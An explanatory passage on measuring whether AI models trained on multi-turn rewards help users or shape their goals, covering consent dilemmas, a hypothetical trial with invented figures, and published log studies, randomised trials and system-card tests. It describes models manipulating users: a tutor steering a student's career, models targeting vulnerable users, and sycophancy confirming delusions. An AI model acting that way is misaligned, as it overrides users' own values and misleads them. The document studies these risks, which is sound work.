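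The method doesn't require the tutor to keep the student's plans fixed. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent trained on the path-specific objective takes the long path, but if the person ends up in the river by accident, it uses the short one. The tutor could likewise switch to examples from engineering if the student chose that career after talking to her aunt.

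To use the method, a developer has to know a great deal:

- which causes affect which parts of the student's mind, so that her skill, her interest and her plans can be treated separately
- what the default behaviour is, and how her plans would develop under it
- what her plans and interests are now, at least in part
- which of these are delicate, which the paper describes as a complicated ethical decision.

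The last choice can be hard, as with a student's interest in mathematics. If the developer treats that interest as delicate, the tutor gets no credit for lessons that work by making her curious. If not, the tutor has an incentive to produce enthusiasm by any means that works. The developer could ask the student whether she wants to become more interested.

Experiments alone can't settle the second item either. Farquhar and colleagues point out that they generally can't identify the quantity the method needs, except for effects of a single step. Nobody can observe a student who had the lessons but whose plans developed as if she hadn't. A simulation can calculate the quantity if its model of how people change is right. Otherwise the developer has to approximate it, for example by assuming that her plans stay as they were on the first day.

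Removing the incentive also doesn't prevent side effects. The paper tested three versions of the method in the simulated news recommender from the work on hidden incentives. All three slowed the drift in users' interests without much loss of accuracy. But even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. An enthusiastic tutor might turn students towards engineering in the same way without having been rewarded for it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore call their method safe only where undirected influence does little harm. They suggest that political beliefs may qualify, since people hear arguments from many directions, but this reason applies less to a student who hears mostly from one tutor.

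### When the user changes her mind

Alice had health problems when she told her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. One evening she told it to forget that and order fast food.

The case for holding her to her first request is that she foresaw making tonight's. She wanted an assistant that would refuse it, so one that gives in as soon as she asks doesn't help her. *Constructive Alignment* cites research on why people make such arrangements. They often plan to wait for the better of two options while both are far off, then switch to the immediate one as it comes within reach. Her request tonight may be such a switch, which she wanted the assistant to help her resist.

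The case for following her present wishes is that she has to live with the refusal and may know something now that she didn't know then. Her health may have improved, or the diet may be making her miserable. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper on how AI should respond when people's moral judgements shift, argues that later decisions can reflect better-formed preferences because people partly construct their preferences as they go along. It also predicts that users will lose trust in a system that ignores legitimate changes of mind.

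The veto rule doesn't help when it forbids both responses. This happens if the original Alice would rather have no assistant than one that orders fast food, and tonight's Alice would rather have no assistant than one that refuses.

A better solution is to separate tonight's order from the arrangement itself. When Alice sets it up, she could agree that the assistant will refuse the order that night but end the arrangement if she still wants to end it the next morning. Her earlier request would then override a passing craving while leaving her free to make a settled change of mind. The stakes are also low, since she can order the food herself. If the assistant controlled all her money, the case for obeying her present wishes would be much stronger.

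Therapy is harder because the user may not be able to describe the aim in much detail. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a developer records his preferences. A chatbot trained to satisfy those preferences would encourage the patterns, even if he would have come to question them on his own. Scoring the chatbot by his initial preferences therefore fails him. But he might also ask for help with his anxiety and then want to stop halfway through a difficult exercise.

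On the prior-consent view, Charlie asked to be less anxious, and wanting to avoid the exercise is part of the problem. On the other view, his distress may show that the exercise is harming him, and he has the best evidence of that. *Constructive Alignment* notes that bioethicists distinguish autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness, and that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for problems such as addiction. This can justify offering help that changes what someone wants, but it is a poor reason to let a chatbot disregard a user's "stop", particularly if the chatbot earns more reward when the user continues. Charlie's earlier consent allows the chatbot to suggest the exercise again tomorrow, whereas Alice explicitly asked to be refused.

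### Consent that the assistant has shaped

The tutor spends two months of lessons telling the algebra student that she thinks like an engineer, then asks whether she would like career advice too. She says yes. She has now stated the aim beforehand, and the agreed domain includes engineering, but the tutor's earlier remarks may have influenced her answer.

Someone who gives priority to present wishes can point out that earlier influences shape all consent. Teachers and parents shape what young people agree to, and we don't usually treat the young people's decisions as invalid for that reason. Refusing to accept her answer would also mean that she could never widen the arrangement, however good her reasons. Someone who gives priority to prior consent can reply that the tutor is relying on permission that its own unsanctioned influence produced. If each new permission makes her more likely to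 grant the next, she could agree to every step and still end up with an arrangement she would have refused at the start.

The wording of a question can also affect the answer. *Constructive Alignment* cites classic experiments in which more people favoured a medical treatment when they read its survival rate than when they read its mortality rate, although the probabilities were the same. A tutor that decides when and how to ask for permission can therefore pick the moment and wording most likely to get a yes.

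The student can limit this before the first lesson by naming the subjects on which the tutor may not seek new permission itself. If she later wants career advice, a teacher at her school could ask her about it, using wording fixed in advance. The tutor's praise may still influence her answer. But if the developer also leaves her consent, and any gains that result from it, out of the tutor's reward, training won't have rewarded the tutor for obtaining that consent.

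## How can one tell whether an assistant is helping its users or shaping them?

A developer can test an assistant's effect on its users much as researchers test a medicine. Suppose 1,600 people are each about to write a grant application. First, they fill in a form about what the application should achieve, how thoroughly they want to source it and how they think reviewers read. It also covers matters the task shouldn't affect, such as their career plans. The developer then randomly assigns them to four groups of 400. One group works without an assistant, one uses a model trained on next-turn rewards, and the other two each use a model trained with a different multi-turn objective. The developer doesn't give the form to any of the models, because a model could use the answers to tailor its arguments.

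Afterwards, readers who don't know which group each writer was in check each application against the goal on the first form. Everyone, including people who gave up, fills in the form again and explains any changed answers. A month later, they say whether they still endorse the goal they ended up with. The group without an assistant is essential because people also change their minds on their own, and filling in a form about goals may prompt some to reconsider.

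All figures in this table are invented. It counts the people who changed their goal, because opposite changes would cancel out in an average.

| Measure | No assistant | Next-turn model | Multi-turn model A | Multi-turn model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Applications that meet the goal recorded at the start | 40% | 46% | 63% | 44% |
| Users who changed their goal and gave a reason that checks out | 4% | 5% | 14% | 6% |
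| Users who changed their goal without such a reason | 6% | 7% | 6% | 24% |
| Users who endorse their final goal a month later | 85% | 84% | 88% | 87% |

People are equally happy with both multi-turn models, and satisfaction is high, but only model A clearly helps them do what they set out to do. More people change their goals with model A than when working alone (20% against 10%), and the whole increase comes from people with a sound reason. With model B, 24% change their goal without a sound reason, compared with 6% of those who work alone. The model's effect is therefore 18 points, with a 95% interval of about 13 to 23. The last row hardly helps to tell the two models apart, because people whom model B has persuaded endorse their new goals as sincerely as anyone else.

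A trial's overall result can hide harm to small groups of vulnerable users. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to target the 2% of simulated users who would reward harmful advice, and standard evaluations missed it. In this trial, 2% is eight people per trial group. Even if a model changed the goals of all eight, the overall figure would rise by two points, which is within the margin of error. With ordinary recruitment, the developer would need 5,000 participants per trial group to include 100 such people in each. Recruiting extra vulnerable users and reporting their results separately is more practical. The developer should define these subgroups in advance, because comparing twenty subgroups afterwards can be expected to produce about one apparently significant difference by chance.

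### When a change of mind is a reason for concern

A good assistant should often change people's minds. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) distinguish harmful influence from changes in behaviour and even from the loss of a skill. Someone who relies on satellite navigation may forget how to steer by the stars, but she still sees the world accurately and acts on her own values. The developer can make three comparisons to tell whether model B's users have learned something or given in to pressure.

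The simplest test is to check whether the user's new belief is true. One user leaves sources out of her grant application because the funder's guidelines tell applicants to, which the developer can look up. Another leaves them out because she now believes, falsely, that reviewers never check sources. An assistant can also mislead people with true facts that all favor one side, so the developer should test beliefs with a fixed list of questions covering both sides of the issue. Checking for truth doesn't help when the change is purely one of taste, such as coming to prefer a more informal style.

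The developer can also tell half of the users, chosen at random, how the assistant argued, for example that it raised the subject of sources six times and never mentioned that this funder audits references. If many of them return to their first goal, the change depended on their not knowing this. That is evidence about whether users would accept the means, one of the tests of sanctioned influence. However, some people may reject good advice merely because they learn that a machine was steering them. Model A's users should therefore get the same kind of disclosure, so that the developer can compare the two groups' reactions.

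Finally, the developer can ask people who never talked to the assistant. The group without an assistant is ideal because its members started with the same mix of goals. After the last survey, they read the facts from model B's conversations as a plain list. If 9% say they would change their goal, whereas 30% of model B's users did, the facts alone explain little of the change. The rest could come from pressure or from patient explanation that a list can't provide, so it helps to check whether model A leaves a similar gap. Outsiders can also judge facts and methods better than goals, since they don't have to live with the result.

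### What conversation logs can show

Most developers can get evidence more easily from the records of real conversations they already have. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic at the time, analysed 1.5 million conversations held on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, during one week in December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions conflict with those values.

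Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into putting economic needs first even though she cares more about the forest. Or it might write a public comment for her that doesn't express her view.

One can rarely tell from a transcript what someone really values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. That potential is severe if, for instance, the assistant confirms a delusion or the user hands over all her moral judgements to it. Claude models rated each conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe.

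| Finding in the December sample | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken an action that conflicted with her values | 0.018% |
| Signs of severe vulnerability in the user | about 0.3% |

Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer than severe potential to distort beliefs, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The assistant most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with what users already thought, and it seldom invented facts. Most of the users it agreed with in this way sought its agreement and built on it.

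In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which a user had visibly adopted a distorted belief. The rate was well below average when there were signs, often including regret, that a user had acted against their values. Approval therefore seems to fall when users notice the harm, and someone who has adopted a false belief usually hasn't noticed it.

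Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a reward model that developers train on comparisons of replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to provoke disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had the preference model pick the best from larger and larger sets. Picking from larger sets neither reduced the share of disempowering replies nor raised it much. The preference model, which Anthropic had trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, didn't favor such replies as strongly as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might suggest, but it didn't reliably screen them out either. The prompts were artificial, so the result is only weak evidence of how often this matters in ordinary use.

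### What logs can't show about cause

Suppose a man already believes that his colleagues are spying on him. He asks Claude whether they are, and Claude says yes. The log shows what he believed and that Claude agreed, but not what he would have believed if Claude had disagreed or if he had never asked. In the invented trial, model B's logs could at best show that 30% of its users changed their goals, but not that 10% do so without any assistant.

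The ratings have the same problem, since people who want confirmation may give more thumbs-up whatever the assistant writes. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the same users would have rated other replies. They also found that disempowerment potential in rated conversations rose during 2025, especially after May, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have contributed, but the rise was gradual and could also have come from users becoming more open about their problems or from more vulnerable people giving ratings.

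Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the assistant. Classifier mistakes could also make the figures too high. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, as high as the reported rate of distorted beliefs. In validation, more than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a person's, but one level is a large error on a four-level scale.

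### Trials that last for weeks

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a design close to the one described above. They assigned 1,364 American adults to one of three versions of GPT-4o or to no AI. One version affirmed users' views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. Over three weeks, the AI groups had twelve conversations about personal situations in which the user was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

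The affirming version left people slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than the neutral one did (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). It also narrowed the gap between their inclination to seek advice from friends and family and their inclination to seek it from the AI by 0.37 points. Both effects were about a fifth of a standard deviation. The two versions did not differ significantly in their effects on time spent with other people, how well people felt others understood them, or intellectual humility. The main effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or high prior trust in AI advice. This suggests that such influence can reach ordinary users, although the analysis could have missed a more susceptible group as small as 2%.

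The social satisfaction result compares two assistants, so it doesn't establish how people would have felt without one. The group without AI completed only the first and last surveys, not the weekly ones. The trial is also too small to study rare events. The five studies by Ibrahim and colleagues included 12,766 conversations. At the rate Sharma and colleagues found on Claude.ai, only about ten of these would have severe potential to distort beliefs. Developers therefore need logs to find rare harms, as well as trials to establish what causes common ones.

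In one of the five studies, 500 people briefly tried all three versions, and 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one. They chose it mainly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them, not because its advice was more useful. A developer who trained on these choices would favour the version that lowered social satisfaction in the longer trial.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly an assistant tried to form a relationship with its users. They added a chosen amount of one pattern to the internal activations of a Llama model, or subtracted it. At the friendly end, the model joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have lived experience. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

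| Outcome after or during the four weeks | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding versions |
|---|---|
| Sadness when conversations end (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Belief that AI systems really are conscious (0–100) | +4.9 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | 0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

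The null results on health are informative because the intervals exclude all but very small average effects. People who talked to the friendlier versions became more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious. Facts don't explain this shift, since a model's jokes and claims about its feelings are poor evidence of consciousness. A single conversation had no significant effect on this belief a month later, so a one-session test would have missed the shift.

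People found the friendlier versions more engaging, but this advantage also shrank, from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues conclude that ratings from single conversations, which developers typically use for training, overstate how much people will like such an assistant later. But training on longer-term results would help only if the developer chose the right measure. People became sadder over the month when conversations ended, so rewarding an assistant when users return might favour a version that they missed more even though they enjoyed it less.

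Even a large trial can be hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomised whether people used text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and whether conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists questions registered in advance that also compare kinds of chatbot and conversation with each other.

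Heavier users in this trial ended up lonelier and more dependent, but this is a correlation, since participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Someone having a lonely month may talk to a chatbot more. Fang and colleagues also report that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time. But the expressive voice made people talk longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text, so adjusting for time removes part of the effect the trial should measure.

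A comparison group can also keep a developer from attributing an effect to the wrong feature. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) gave 992 people relationship advice on five consecutive days. Depending on the group, the assistant remembered earlier conversations, knew the person's answers to a survey, or had no personal information. Changes in how competent, useful and close people found the assistant came mainly from repeated use, not personalisation. Personalisation did affect some attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information. The researchers planned the trial to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed effects as small as those of the affirming assistant.

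*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) followed up with participants two to three weeks after a single 20-minute conversation. Of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75.6% reported following its advice, compared with 59.5% of a control group who had only chatted about hobbies. This 16-point difference suggests less influence than the 75.6% alone would. The personal advice temporarily lowered well-being, but at the follow-up the two groups' well-being did not differ.

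Luettgau and colleagues used a filter that caught potentially harmful replies and had the model write new ones. Without it, about 1% of participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. Such precautions are necessary, but they make the assistant in the trial safer than the same model without them.

### What developers publish

OpenAI's system cards, the documents that describe its models' safety tests, now include tests of whether a model encourages emotional reliance. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced these tests in October 2025. They check whether a reply breaks the company's rules on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it.

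OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update, also includes tests on whole conversations, in which a language model plays a difficult user and responds to the assistant. The score is the share of the assistant's messages that follow the rules. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.961, and the model it replaced scored 0.989. OpenAI describes the two as largely comparable on these tests, except on self-harm, where the new model did significantly worse.

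Scores per message can make problems in long conversations look small. If violations were independent, a score of 0.961 would mean that 55% of conversations with twenty assistant messages contained at least one violation, compared with 20% for a score of 0.989. Violations probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make both figures lower. The tests are deliberately hard, so they don't estimate how often violations occur in normal use. OpenAI reports that it saw no increase in undesirable replies about emotional reliance, mental health or self-harm when it tried the new model with real users. It also says it is investigating why the two kinds of test disagree.

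OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) says the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. It reports better results than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance in tests for users under 18. Those tests, like the simulated conversations, assess the assistant's replies. They can detect a model that tells a teenager it is her only real friend, but not one whose replies all follow the rules while its users gradually lose interest in talking to other people. Anderson and colleagues similarly argue that single-session tests miss small nudges, which can lead to growing over-reliance, entrenched beliefs and loss of confidence in one's own abilities. To measure these effects, a developer has to follow real people for weeks and compare them with others who used a different assistant or none.
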